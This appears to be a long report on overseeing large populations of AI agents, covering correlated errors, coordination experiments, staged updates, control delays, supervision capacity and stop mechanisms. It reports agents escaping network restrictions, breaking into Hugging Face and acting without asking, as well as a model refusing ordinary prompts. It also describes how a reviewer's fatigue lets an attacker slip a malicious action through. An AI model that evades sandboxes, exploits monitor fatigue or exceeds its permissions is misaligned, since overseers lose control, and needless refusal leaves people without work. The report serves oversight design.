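| Hossain and colleagues | 3 leading models | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |

The company's agents are copies of the same model, so the correlation r is probably higher for them. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. With r = 0.53, even 10,000 agents would count as fewer than two independent ones.

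More accurate models also tend to be more alike in the mistakes they make. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of exam questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. The overlap was larger for models from the same company, and also for accurate models in general. The company should still want better models because they make fewer mistakes, but it can't expect other models to catch as many of the mistakes that remain.

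Voting therefore corrects fewer errors than people might hope. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a wrong answer often got more votes.

People's errors are correlated too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. With r = 0.2, the company's fifty engineers would count as about 4.6 independent ones. Their opinions are valuable mainly because the engineers probably make different mistakes from the agents.

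These figures come from language questions, preferences and forecasts, and r may be quite different for software testing. Hossain and colleagues also warn that the effective number doesn't predict how accurate a vote will be. The company could estimate r for its own work by planting a few hundred known faults and recording which agents miss each one.

### Why identical agents can't choose a leader

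Agents without a superior sometimes have to choose a leader from among themselves, for instance to merge a finished release. Angluin (1980), in *Local and Global Properties in Networks of Processors*, showed that identical processes in a ring can't do this without randomness. The processes run the same program, have no names and start in the same state. In every round, each sends its neighbour the same message and receives the same one, so they all end up in the same state again. If one declares itself leader, they all do at the same time (Aspnes, *Leader election*).

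Processes with distinct names can choose a leader by agreeing that the highest name wins. Processes without names can use random numbers instead. *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, by Itai and Rodeh, describes a method in which each of n processes volunteers with probability 1/n. The volunteers send signals round the ring so that every process can count them. If there is exactly one volunteer, it becomes the leader. If there are several, only they stay in the running, and if there are none, everyone tries again. In a large ring, the first trip round the ring produces a single volunteer about 37% of the time, and the method takes an average of 2.44 trips. No fixed number of trips is certain to be enough, but very long delays are unlikely.

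The theorem doesn't strictly apply to the company, because its agents have names and their output is somewhat random. But a model may respond so consistently that its copies behave almost like Angluin's processes.

### Nine agents and two servers

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, University of Tokyo, 2026) measured the harm such consistency can do. The researchers gave each of 16 agents one job to complete before a deadline on either of two simulated servers. Server A had recovered from a failure and could now complete six jobs a round. Server B could always complete two. The status report was two rounds old, so it still listed A as down.

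In the main tests, a program fixed the early rounds so that nine jobs and one round remained. The agents also saw a record showing that a request to A had just succeeded. They chose at the same time and couldn't communicate.

If m agents choose A and b choose B, the servers complete min(m, 6) + min(b, 2) jobs. When all nine chose A, the servers completed 6 + 0 = 6 jobs, and three agents missed the deadline while B stood idle. If seven had chosen A and two had chosen B, they would have completed 6 + 2 = 8 jobs. Crowding onto A was also against each agent's own interest. If the other eight choose A, an agent that joins them has a six-in-nine chance of success, while one that chooses B is certain to succeed.

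Agents with the same weights and the same input choose the larger server, A, with the same probability. The best probability is 74%, which gives an average of 7.40 completed jobs. Some jobs are still lost because too many agents sometimes choose the same server by chance. None of the five models did this well. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol sent almost every request to A and completed about six jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite sent two thirds of its requests to the smaller server and completed 4.88. Telling Haiku and Luna how many agents were competing didn't solve the problem.

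The researchers then put a number between 0 and 1 in each prompt without explaining what it was for. The table shows the average number of jobs completed.

| Model | No number | Same number for the whole group | Different number for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

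The researchers used the same prompts for the last two columns but grouped them differently. Sol's agents sent 160 of 216 requests to A when the numbers were the same within a group and 158 when they differed. An engineer looking at one agent at a time would have seen no difference between a group that wasted capacity and one that used nearly all of it.

Sol treated the number as a threshold. In a related test, it usually chose B when the number was above 0.7 and never when it was below. Haiku ignored the number until the researchers added a rule that sent agents with numbers below 0.22 to B and the rest to A. Haiku and Sol followed the rule exactly and completed 7.46 jobs, but the rule didn't help Luna. Opus refused a third of the prompts that contained an unexplained number. So a remedy that works for one model may fail when the company switches to another.

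A simple program given the capacities could assign seven jobs to A and two to B and complete eight every time. Crowding does no harm if there is enough room or time. When only six jobs remained, or the agents had a second round, all choosing A did not reduce the number of jobs that Haiku and Luna completed.

### Asking for randomness and supplying it

The company might try telling its agents to choose at random. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) found that this helps only partly. Groups of four agents shared the goal of having a third of the group take part in a task. When all four saw the same identifier, a long string of digits and letters, they all made the same choice in 91% of the groups running GPT-6 Sol and 88% of those running Gemini 3.8 Flash. Independent agents would have done so about a fifth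 of the time.

When explicitly told to choose at random and independently, agents were still unanimous in 61% and 69% of groups. Giving each agent its own random number worked much better. In all 768 answers across the three models tested, agents took part exactly when their number was below one third.

The inputs also have to differ in the part that the models rely on. Some systems generate identifiers that begin with the time of creation, so those created in the same millisecond start with the same digits. Agents with such identifiers took part about 94% of the time instead of 33%, because the models mostly relied on the leading digits. If the company starts thousands of agents at once, they may behave alike even if their names all differ, so its software should generate the random numbers itself.

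### A traffic warning for agents and people

Advice can also make agents behave alike. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), the same researchers had 50 agents running GPT-5.4 mini choose between two identical roads every day for 60 days. A trip took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of drivers on that road, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip. Each agent remembered its own recent trips, and the researchers varied the message they sent the agents each day.

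| Daily message | Typical travel time |
|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel time on each road | 71 minutes |
| A tip naming yesterday's less crowded road | 64 minutes |
| The tip, plus a warning that many drivers might follow it | 95 minutes |

Without a message, nearly all the agents changed roads every day, so the crowd moved back and forth. With the warning, about 96% stayed on the crowded road because they expected the other one to fill up. When 47 agents were on one road and 3 on the other, the trip on the crowded road took 95 minutes. An agent there could have cut this to 26 minutes if it had been the only one to switch. The researchers extended the ten runs to 100 days, and the pattern continued in all of them.

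One person might reason as these agents do, but people in a group have many different habits. Twelve groups of 20 people averaged about 62 minutes, whether they received travel times or the tip with the warning. Some people nearly always followed the tip and others hardly ever did, so together they used both roads. The researchers also formed 24 mixed groups and gave them all the warning.

| Agents in a group of 20 | Everyone | People | Agents |
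|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 minutes | 61.3 minutes | 61.2 minutes |
| 10 | 61.9 minutes | 57.2 minutes | 66.5 minutes |
| 15 | 71.0 minutes | 43.5 minutes | 80.2 minutes |

People gradually learned to take the road that the agents avoided. This kept the average trip time down, but the agents had much longer trips. If customers of different companies sent agents to compete for appointments or computing time, the customers whose agents ran on the same popular model could lose out in the same way.

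The warning did less harm with some other models, adding about three minutes with Claude Haiku 4.5 and five with Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.4 mini averaged 70 to 75 minutes under the warning when it reasoned before answering. Newer models aren't necessarily safer, since GPT-6 Luna at its default setting crowded one road even with the tip alone. Every prompt also told the agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged the problem.

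The average travel time was 65 minutes when five of 20 agents received the warning and the others received yesterday's travel times, compared with 71 minutes when no agents got the warning and 95 when all of them did. This is a reason for the company not to send the same advice about a busy server to all 10,000 agents.

### What shared weights make easier

Similar behaviour is useful when agents need to agree. If the nine agents had needed to pick the same server, most of the models would have done so without exchanging messages. An agent can probably also understand a note from another copy of itself more easily than one from a different model, though both copies may overlook the same ambiguity.

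Correcting copies is easy as well. If the model misunderstands the rounding rule, the company can change the model's weights or standing instructions once, and all 7,000 writing agents will follow the new version. With 7,000 employees, the company would have to train each one and then check who had understood.

Copies may also have fewer conflicts of interest. Shulman (2010) made this argument in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* about software that imitates a particular human brain. The owner would save one state of the software and test its loyalty thoroughly, including in staged situations. Every copy of that state would start with the same motives, so the owner wouldn't have to test each one. Experience might change a copy's values, so the owner would delete it after a short time and start a fresh one. The copies would accept being deleted if they cared more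 about a common aim than about their own survival.

Shulman calls such a group a superorganism and expects its members to cooperate without laws or contracts. Two rival groups could enforce a treaty through inspection teams made up of copies from both sides. But the same methods could give a dictator a perfectly uniform army and police force, and every copy would have any bad values in the saved state.

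The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, published on Overcoming Bias, that agents with perfectly matched values can still coordinate poorly. He argued that property rights, contracts and trade already provide many of the same benefits, and that replacing every copy with one standard version would lose what copies learn in specialised jobs.

Hanson's first point looks right for current agents. In the test with identifiers, the four agents shared a goal and still failed to divide themselves up. In the sepsis experiments, same-model teams also produced less safe work than single agents. Sharing weights doesn't guarantee sharing goals, either. If the company tells one agent to cut refunds and another to keep customers happy, the two may work against each other even though they are copies.

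The proposal to test one saved state is more useful. The company can examine a single agent far more carefully than 10,000 different ones, and it can restart its agents often so that they stay close to the version it tested. Each restart discards what the agent has learned unless the agent writes it down, and any mistakes in those notes will pass to its successor. The company would still have to test groups of agents separately.

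### One bad update reaches every agent

A mistaken correction spreads as easily as a good one. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers' Windows computers a new file to help its software recognise attacks. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. In those 78 minutes, the file caused more than 8 million computers to restart repeatedly, as reported in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. It took ten days to get about 99% of the affected software back online. Mac and Linux computers were unaffected because the file was only for Windows.

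CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the specification for these files, which listed 21 inputs, and the software on customers' computers, which supplied only 20. Earlier files accepted any value for the last input, so the software never had to read it. The new file required a particular value, and the software crashed when it tried to read the missing input. An automatic checker had approved the file because it was also written for 21 inputs. The checker thus contained the same mistake as the specification, and a testing agent might likewise make the same mistake as the writing agent whose work it tests.

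CrowdStrike already released its program code in stages, but it sent these files to everyone at once because it treated them as configuration data. The company with 10,000 agents could easily make the same mistake by staging new weights but changing its agents' standing instructions all at once. A sentence in those instructions can change behaviour as much as new weights can, as the traffic warning did.

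In a staged release, the company first installs an update on a small test group, often called a canary. It watches for trouble during a waiting period, then extends the update to a larger group and waits again. If something goes wrong at any stage, it returns that group to the old version.

Suppose an update makes every writing agent produce one bad change an hour, and the company takes 78 minutes to notice the problem and withdraw the update. The agents would produce 9,100 bad changes in that time if the company updated all 7,000 at once, but only 91 if it started with 70.

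Rare faults take longer to find. If the update spoils one change in 1,000, the 70 agents would need about 43 hours to reach a 95% chance of producing at least one bad change. A group of 700 would need a little over four hours but would put ten times as many agents at risk. The company also has to recognise the bad change, which is less likely if the testing agents received the same update.

A small group can't show problems that arise only when thousands of agents act together. If the new version makes every agent prefer the same server, that server may cope with 70 agents but be overwhelmed by 7,000. The company therefore also has to test the update under a simulated full load, and watch how the agents' choices are spread at each stage.

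### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | What it does | Main cost | Design that needs it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different model for checking | Makes the checker less likely to repeat the writer's mistakes | Separate testing and instructions for each model | Hierarchical, where a superior may be the only check |
| Different inputs or roles | Gives agents different evidence or different jobs | Somebody must divide them sensibly, and no agent sees everything | Mixed, where several reviewers check the same work |
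| Random numbers | Spread simultaneous choices without a superior | Some imbalance remains, and some models ignore the numbers | Networked |
| Staged updates | Limit the damage from a bad update | Fixes arrive late, and two versions run side by side | Any design in which one model does most of the work |

Using a different model as the checker helps less than it might seem if both models are among the best available. The leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested were wrong about 8% of the time. If two such models had to approve every action, and their errors had the measured correlation of 0.56, they would let through about 4.8% of bad actions, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent.

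Pairing a leading model with one of the weaker open-weight models, which were wrong 34% of the time, would let through about 3.6% of bad actions, because the two models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07. But this pair would block about 38% of good actions, compared with 11% for the two leading models. A weaker model is therefore more useful for raising objections for a person or a stronger model to examine than for vetoing actions.

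Giving reviewers different inputs can help even when they all run on one model. A copy that sees only the finished code can't pick up the writer's justifications from the transcript, which is partly why Cursor varies its reviewers. Running the code on old invoices and checking the totals is a better test, because it can expose an error even if every copy misunderstands rounding in the same way. But the company has to supply the correct totals, because agents that share the misunderstanding can't produce them.

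Random numbers take almost no computing and work well for choosing between equally good options, such as which server to use, but they can't be used to judge whether a release is safe. In a hierarchy, the superior can assign servers directly, so it has less need for random numbers.

During a staged update, some agents may round the tax the new way while others still round it the old way. The company can have the same version handle each invoice throughout until the release is complete. It may also need a way to release urgent security fixes faster, with shorter waits but still at least one test group. A hierarchical design needs a separate test for the superior agents, because an update that works well for writing code may make an agent worse at dividing up the work.

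Using more models also gives up some of the advantages of shared weights. If the writing agents ran on five models, the company would have to correct and stage each one separately, and agents might find one another's notes harder to interpret. It seems better to keep the 7,000 writing agents on one model and move the 2,500 testing agents to another. The company would then maintain only two models, and the testing agents would be less likely to share the writing agents' mistakes.

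## Speed: control when agents act faster than people

A staged update limits the damage from a fault only if someone notices it before the next stage begins. Other forms of control have the same weakness, because agents can do a lot of work before anyone reacts.

### The control loop and its delay

Control is a loop in which people or software observe what the agents are doing, decide what to change, send an instruction, wait for it to take effect and then observe again. Suppose a fault in the company's invoices takes 5 minutes to show up in the error reports. An engineer needs 12 minutes to understand it and choose a response, and the agents need another 3 minutes to receive the instruction and finish what they are doing. During this 20-minute loop, the 7,000 writing agents save about 2,300 more changes.

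Agents ten times as fast would save about 23,000. To get back to 2,300, the company would have to shorten the loop to two minutes, but the engineer alone needs 12. Whether a delay is long therefore depends on the agents' pace. Waiting a day for advice is fine for an agent that spends a week on a mathematical proof, but not for one that sends 1,000 invoices a minute. Blycha and colleagues note that speed already strains legal accountability when one person oversees a single agent, because that person remains responsible for actions too fast to follow.

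### How delay makes a population overshoot

Delay also causes trouble when the agents correct themselves. Suppose the deploying agents adjust their releases to keep the live system at 100% of its intended load. The load starts at 60%, and every minute the agents change it by half the gap between 100% and the load in the latest report.

| Age of the report | First peak | Next low | Next peak |
|---|---|---|---|
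| Up to date | Never above 100% | – | – |
| 1 minute | 110% | 98% | 101% |
| 2 minutes | 130% | 78% | 116% |
| 3 minutes | 150% | 40% | 171% |

When the reports are two minutes old, the agents keep adding releases for two minutes after the load reaches 100%, because the reports still show spare room. Then they cut back for too long. When the reports are three minutes old, each swing is larger than the last, even though every agent follows a sensible rule.

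The company could get fresher reports or make the agents react more gently. If the agents closed only a quarter of the gap each minute, the load would peak at 115% even with three-minute-old reports, and then settle. But they would also respond more slowly to real changes. Copies of one model are especially likely to overshoot, because they tend to react alike.

### How much delay a network can tolerate

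For the averaging rule, in which agents repeatedly move their values towards those of their neighbours, there is an exact limit. Suppose every link works in both directions and has the same delay τ, and each agent compares its neighbours' old values with its own value from the same moment. Reza Olfati-Saber and Richard Murray proved in *Consensus problems in networks of agents with switching topology and time-delays* (2004) that the agents always settle on the average if, and only if,

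τ < π / (2λₙ)

where λₙ is the largest eigenvalue of the network's Laplacian matrix.

Looking at one pattern of disagreement at a time gives the limit. With a delay τ, a pattern of size y and eigenvalue λ changes at the rate −λ × y(t − τ). If the correction arrives a quarter of a cycle late, the agents push hardest just as the disagreement passes through zero, so they carry it over to the other side and the oscillation never dies out. Substituting y = cos(ωt) into the equation shows that this happens when ω = λ and λτ = π/2. As the delay grows, the pattern with the largest eigenvalue reaches that point first, even though it fades fastest when there is no delay.

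The table compares four ways to connect 1,000 agents. It assumes that an agent 10 units below a single neighbour starts rising at 10 units a minute.

| Arrangement | Most links at one agent | Slowest fading rate (λ₂) | Largest eigenvalue (λₙ) | Delay must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 0.00004 | 4 | 24 seconds |
| Ten random neighbours each | 10 | About 4 | About 16 | About 6 seconds |
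| Star (one hub linked to all others) | 999 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.09 seconds |
| Fully connected | 999 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.09 seconds |

The star, which resembles an extreme hierarchy, tolerates the same tiny delay as the fully connected group, which is an extreme network. A deeper hierarchy tolerates a much longer delay. With a span of 10, no agent has more than 11 links, and λₙ is never more than twice the largest number of links, so the agents can tolerate delays of at least 4 seconds. How many links any one agent has matters more here than whether the design is a hierarchy or a network.

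*Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray, 2007) advises against using hubs to reach agreement. It also describes a simulated formation of vehicles that became unstable when one vehicle started using its position relative to one more neighbour. Extra information that arrives late can make a group harder to control.

A hub can protect itself against delay by responding to the average of its neighbours' values instead of their sum. If every agent in the star does this, the tolerable delay rises from 0.09 seconds to 47 seconds. But the group then settles on an average weighted by each agent's number of links, so the hub's own value gets half the weight.

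Language-model agents don't follow this rule exactly, so the company can't take its own limits directly from the table. It can still avoid the worst arrangement, in which one agent reacts strongly to old messages from hundreds of others.

### Fast loops under slow ones

Engineers usually deal with delay by nesting fast control loops inside slower ones. A drone corrects its balance many times a second, while a person chooses its destination every few minutes. Olfati-Saber and colleagues recommend making each vehicle stable by itself before adding a slower loop that keeps the formation together. Each outer loop should be several times slower than the one inside it, so that the inner loop has settled before the outer one responds to the result.

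The upper levels then control the lower ones mostly by setting limits in advance. The company could divide its decisions like this:

| Time available | Decision | Who or what makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Whether an action is within the agent's permissions, budget and rate limit | Fixed software rules |
| Seconds to minutes | Which server takes a job, and whether to undo a release that raises the error rate | Deploying agents and monitoring software |
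| Minutes to hours | Whether to move agents between jobs, and how to answer unusual requests | Lead agents and the engineers on duty |
| Days | How high the limits are, how many agents may run and what they may work on | Engineers and managers |

The limits depend partly on how long people take to respond. Suppose the company could bear $10,000 in mistaken refunds, and people need 20 minutes to notice a problem and react. All its agents together should then pay out no more than $500 a minute, however fast they work. At night, when the response might take an hour, the limit should fall to about $167 a minute. A rush of legitimate refunds may also hit the limit, and those customers will have to wait until an engineer raises it.

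Fast rules can only make simple checks. Software can tell in milliseconds that a refund exceeds $1,000, but a tax-rounding error passes every such rule, so a slower level has to find it. If the engineers change the limits every few minutes in response to each rise and fall, they bring back the overshoot that separating the levels was meant to prevent.

Local loops also have to work when they can't reach the level above. *GURU* (2026) describes a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which one commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, including in trials without communications or satellite navigation. In *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)*, a set of slides for a newer DARPA programme, Jha (2026) argues that central control prevents AI agents from adapting quickly. Jha proposes that agents coordinate as peers instead, each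 with a controller to keep it in its role. This fits the theory of delay, but Jha acknowledges that experiments with decentralised coordination have so far involved fewer than 50 agents on simple missions.

### How many agents one person can supervise

Roboticists call the number of robots that one person can control the fan-out. The usual formula is

fan-out = NT / IT + 1

where NT, the neglect time, is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and IT, the interaction time, is how long a person then needs to put it back on course. The 1 stands for the robot that the person is dealing with at the moment.

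If the company's agents can work alone for 20 minutes and then need 2 minutes of attention, one person can handle 11 of them, and 10,000 agents need about 909 people. The company's fifty engineers would be enough only if each agent could work alone for more than six and a half hours between two-minute interventions, or needed only six seconds of attention after every 20 minutes of work.

Even 11 agents per person is too optimistic, because it leaves the person no spare time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which performance fell significantly once people were busy more than 70% of the time. At 70%, one person can handle seven agents, and the company needs more than 1,400 people.

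Cummings and Mitchell add the time a machine spends waiting for help, which turns the formula into NT / (IT + WT) + 1. A drone may wait because its operator is busy with another, or because the operator hasn't noticed it needs help. In their experiment with four simulated drones, including waiting times cut the predicted fan-out by up to 67%, mostly because of problems operators had not noticed. The prediction still fell by 36% when the drones were highly automated and operators only had to manage exceptions. That reduction would take the company from 11 agents per person to seven.

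People also don't leave a machine alone for as long as they could. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, first measured how long simulated robots could run by themselves, and got times much longer than those in actual use. Users stepped in early when they saw an obstacle ahead or didn't trust the robot to avoid it. An engineer who checks every 5 minutes on an agent that could run for 20 can supervise only three. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) found that the two most common formulas both overestimate fan-out, and that the shortfall grows with the gap between what a robot can do and what its supervisor thinks it can do. So better agents alone won't free the engineers' time. The engineers also need a track record that shows how long they can safely leave an agent unsupervised.

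### What happens with large groups of robots

US rules for small civil drones let one person fly only one aircraft at a time without a waiver, according to *GURU*. A commander can manage far more vehicles by directing them in groups instead of individually. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) examines field exercises at US Army training sites in which one person commanded 100 ground and air robots. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* compares the commander to a quarterback, who picks a play and makes small adjustments to it. The commander's estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the commander still completed the missions.

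This is good evidence that one person can direct 100 machines, but much weaker evidence that they can tell whether all 100 are behaving properly. In the dissertation *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, Perkins (2025) finds that commanding agents in groups is necessary at large scale but makes it harder to observe and direct individual agents. An engineer could send one instruction telling all 2,500 testing agents to recheck the refund code, and not notice that three of them had skipped it.

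Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested observation more directly by showing 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones, one of which disappeared, and asking for its colour. Changing the group by two or four drones between clips made little difference to accuracy. When the group grew by eight, people did worse than those who had already been watching a group of that size. After small reductions in group size, people reported a higher workload than the smaller group alone would explain.

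Watching coloured dots is very different from reviewing code, and Hunt and colleagues say that software can do most monitoring in practice. They also cite earlier work showing that no single group size is manageable for every task. The result about sudden growth still matters for agents that can copy themselves. If an engineer's group grows from 200 to 400 overnight, they may miss more than expected for a group of either size, so the company should add agents in steps.

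### Supervision by exception

In supervision by exception, agents carry on without asking unless a case meets a stated condition, such as a failed test or a payment above $1,000. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes this as a way of allocating scarce attention. Whoever sets the conditions has to weigh the burden of interrupting people against the risk of a mistake that nobody can undo.

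Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, already works this way. According to Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. The fleet provided more than 400,000 rides a week, so the assistants had less than two minutes for each. At the same ratio, a company with 10,000 agents would need 233 people. Human Progress reports that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since relaxed the rule.

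A car that asks for help also has to stay safe until the answer comes. Senator Markey's office questioned seven US operators and found that the delay between cars and their remote assistants varied, and that each operator decided for itself how much delay was dangerous. The company's agents face the same problem. An agent with a doubtful payment can hold it, but one that sees the live system failing may do more harm by waiting than by acting, so it needs a safe default, such as restoring the last version that worked.

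Whether supervision by exception works depends mainly on the escalation rate, the share of actions that agents or software pass to people. We again assume that the fifty engineers can answer 500 requests an hour. The table shows how many they would receive.

| What needs permission | 1% escalated | 0.1% escalated | 0.01% escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 finished changes an hour | 70 | 7 | 0.7 |
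| 700,000 single actions an hour (100 per change) | 7,000 | 700 | 70 |
| 7 million single actions an hour (agents ten times as fast) | 70,000 | 7,000 | 700 |

At 700,000 actions an hour, agents that escalate 0.1% of their actions send the engineers 700 requests an hour, 200 more than they can answer. After eight hours, 1,600 requests are waiting. If the agents become ten times as fast, the company has to lower the escalation rate tenfold or accept a queue that grows even faster.

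Queues become long before the engineers reach their limit. Suppose each engineer can answer ten requests an hour and has a separate queue, with requests arriving at random. Standard queueing theory gives an average time from request to answer of 1/(10 − a) hours, where a is the number of requests arriving per hour. That average is 20 minutes at seven requests an hour, one hour at nine and two hours at 9.5. A shared queue shortens the waits, but they still rise steeply near full capacity. The company should therefore plan for about 350 requests an hour, not 500.

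Many of these requests will be false alarms. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a 1% false-alarm rate produces 10,000 alarms for every million harmless actions. If one action in 10,000 is harmful and the software catches 90% of those, the engineers see about 112 alarms for each real problem it catches. After a hundred false alarms, they may well approve the next request without reading it. Reid and colleagues call this oversight saturation and warn that it can persist for a long time before a failure reveals it.

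*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated how such a reviewer affects safety. The reviewer made no mistakes in the first 50 reviews, then became two percentage points less reliable with each further one. Given 125 difficult actions, the reviewer and the software together let through 39% of the dangerous ones when the software escalated everything, but 22% when it escalated 72%. The best escalation rate was below 100% because Turan assumed that reviewers tire, so the simulation doesn't show the best rate for real people. The most useful result is that attackers could exploit this fatigue. With a reviewer who began to tire after 25 reviews, an attacker who hid one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones got it approved 40% of the time when the software escalated 88% of harmless actions. When it escalated 26%, the reviewer still caught the malicious action.

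Agents may also fail to report exceptions. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, relays the journalist Ezra Klein's remark that none of the OpenAI agents behind the unsanctioned message board ever asked a person whether it was all right. Software outside the agents should therefore trigger most escalations, for example when an agent contacts an address it has never used. The engineers also need a random sample of cases that were not escalated, which may include problems that both the agents and the software missed.

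When a request does reach an engineer, they need to understand what the agent has been doing. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that software developers rarely try to follow everything. They treat the agent's plan as a guide to its work and passing tests as a sign of correct code, and they skim the rest. With 140 changes an hour for each engineer, there is no realistic alternative, so the company should focus on making the tests reliable. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that developers mostly measure agents by speed, accuracy and output, and wrongly treat human oversight as a separate matter. The company could also measure how long an engineer needs to understand a request, which is part of the interaction time in the fan-out formula.

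### Davenport's proposal to outlaw large swarms

Tom Davenport, co-author of a book on AI agents, thinks none of this is enough. In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, Davenport (2026) argues that agents need a human in the loop, and that this is possible only for a small group of agents, "perhaps fewer than ten", because no person or group of people could keep track of everything a larger number do. Davenport would therefore outlaw large swarms, and cites the Hugging Face break-in and several other attacks by OpenAI's agents. Davenport also wouldn't rely on agents to monitor one another. Researchers at Google DeepMind propose this kind of monitoring but admit that nobody yet knows how to do it. Blycha and colleagues share part of Davenport's doubt, because monitoring agents face the same risks as the agents they watch, and spotting a problem doesn't prevent it.

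The number is reasonable for close supervision. The fan-out formula gave 11 agents per person, or seven if the person is to have some spare time. But the number depends on the work, and people already supervise larger groups by relying on rules for ordinary cases. Waymo, for example, has 43 cars per assistant.

People can also estimate how often agents go wrong by checking a random sample of their changes. If 1% of changes contain a certain fault, a sample of about 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one, whether it comes from 10,000 agents or a million. At 70 reviews an hour, the engineers would finish the sample in a little over four hours. By then the agents would have saved 30,000 changes, about 300 of them faulty. Sampling therefore works for faults that the company can repair afterwards. To prevent a single disastrous action, the company has to depend on automatic limits on every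 agent.

A ban would also be hard to define. OpenAI meant the 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face case to work separately, so a limit on swarm size might have counted each agent as its own group and allowed the run. The separation between them failed. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, argue that safety will depend on the environment that agents share as well as on each model. Rules about which systems agents can reach and how they can communicate would have addressed the cause more directly than a limit on numbers.

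Davenport's objection is strongest where nobody can say in advance what the limits should be. The company knows what a refund is and how much it can afford to lose on refunds in 20 minutes. A laboratory that lets thousands of agents explore computer networks may have no such figure, and its engineers may not recognise a dangerous action when they see one in a sample. Until the laboratory can set limits and has tested that they hold, it should run only as many agents as its staff can follow. Ten per person is a sensible start.

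## Stopping a population

A company that sets limits on its agents in advance still needs a way to stop them when the limits turn out to be wrong. A stop order takes time to issue and to reach the agents, which keep acting in the meantime.

### What happens before the agents stop

The number of actions they take in that time is

actions = rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to spread the order)

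In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a central system for stopping jobs on its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system ends a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. Cursor's agents, which don't run under this system, have saved changes at a peak rate of 1,000 a second. At that rate, agents could take up to 35,000 more actions in 35 seconds, not counting any taken during detection.

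The other two delays are usually much longer. On 20 September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run that should have had no internet access found a gap in the network restrictions and got an answer from a public chatbot. Infobae's *Todos piden un botón para apagar la IA* (2026) gives the times of OpenAI's response. The last two columns show what faster populations would have done in the same time.

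| Stage | Time | Changes at the company's 7,000 an hour | Actions at 1,000 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| First outside answer (9:50) to top-level alert | 12 minutes | 1,400 | 720,000 |
| Alert to a reviewer seeing it (10:05) | 3 minutes | 350 | 180,000 |
| Reviewer seeing it to staff stopping the run by hand (12:34) | 149 minutes | 17,400 | 8.9 million |
| For comparison: Control Room's maximum | 35 seconds | 68 | 35,000 |

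The real agent did little harm. It asked the chatbot for the capital of France, then sent 18 more requests. But an automatic stop should have ended the run and didn't. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying that this led to confusion about whether the run should have stopped at all. Staff may have assumed the run was allowed to continue because it was still going.

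OpenAI already had a rule for such cases. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that from August the company aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, and expected staff to pause the activity if they couldn't show within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. Under that rule, the September run would have stopped by about 10:35. The company with 10,000 agents could have software enforce the rule. An alert would start a timer, and the agents would stop when it ran out unless a person cancelled the stop. The agents would then stop even if staff couldn't decide what to do, but a false alarm that nobody checked would also halt the work.

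Even if OpenAI met both targets exactly, a population taking 1,000 actions a second would take 3.6 million in that hour. Detecting the problem one minute sooner would prevent 60,000 actions, more than the 35,000 prevented by cutting the 35 seconds to zero.

The sum counts only actions, so the harm also depends on what each action can do. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes training its frontier models without live internet access and having teams of its strongest models try to break out. If that containment holds, a slow stop does much less damage.

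### Stopping the model instead of asking the agent

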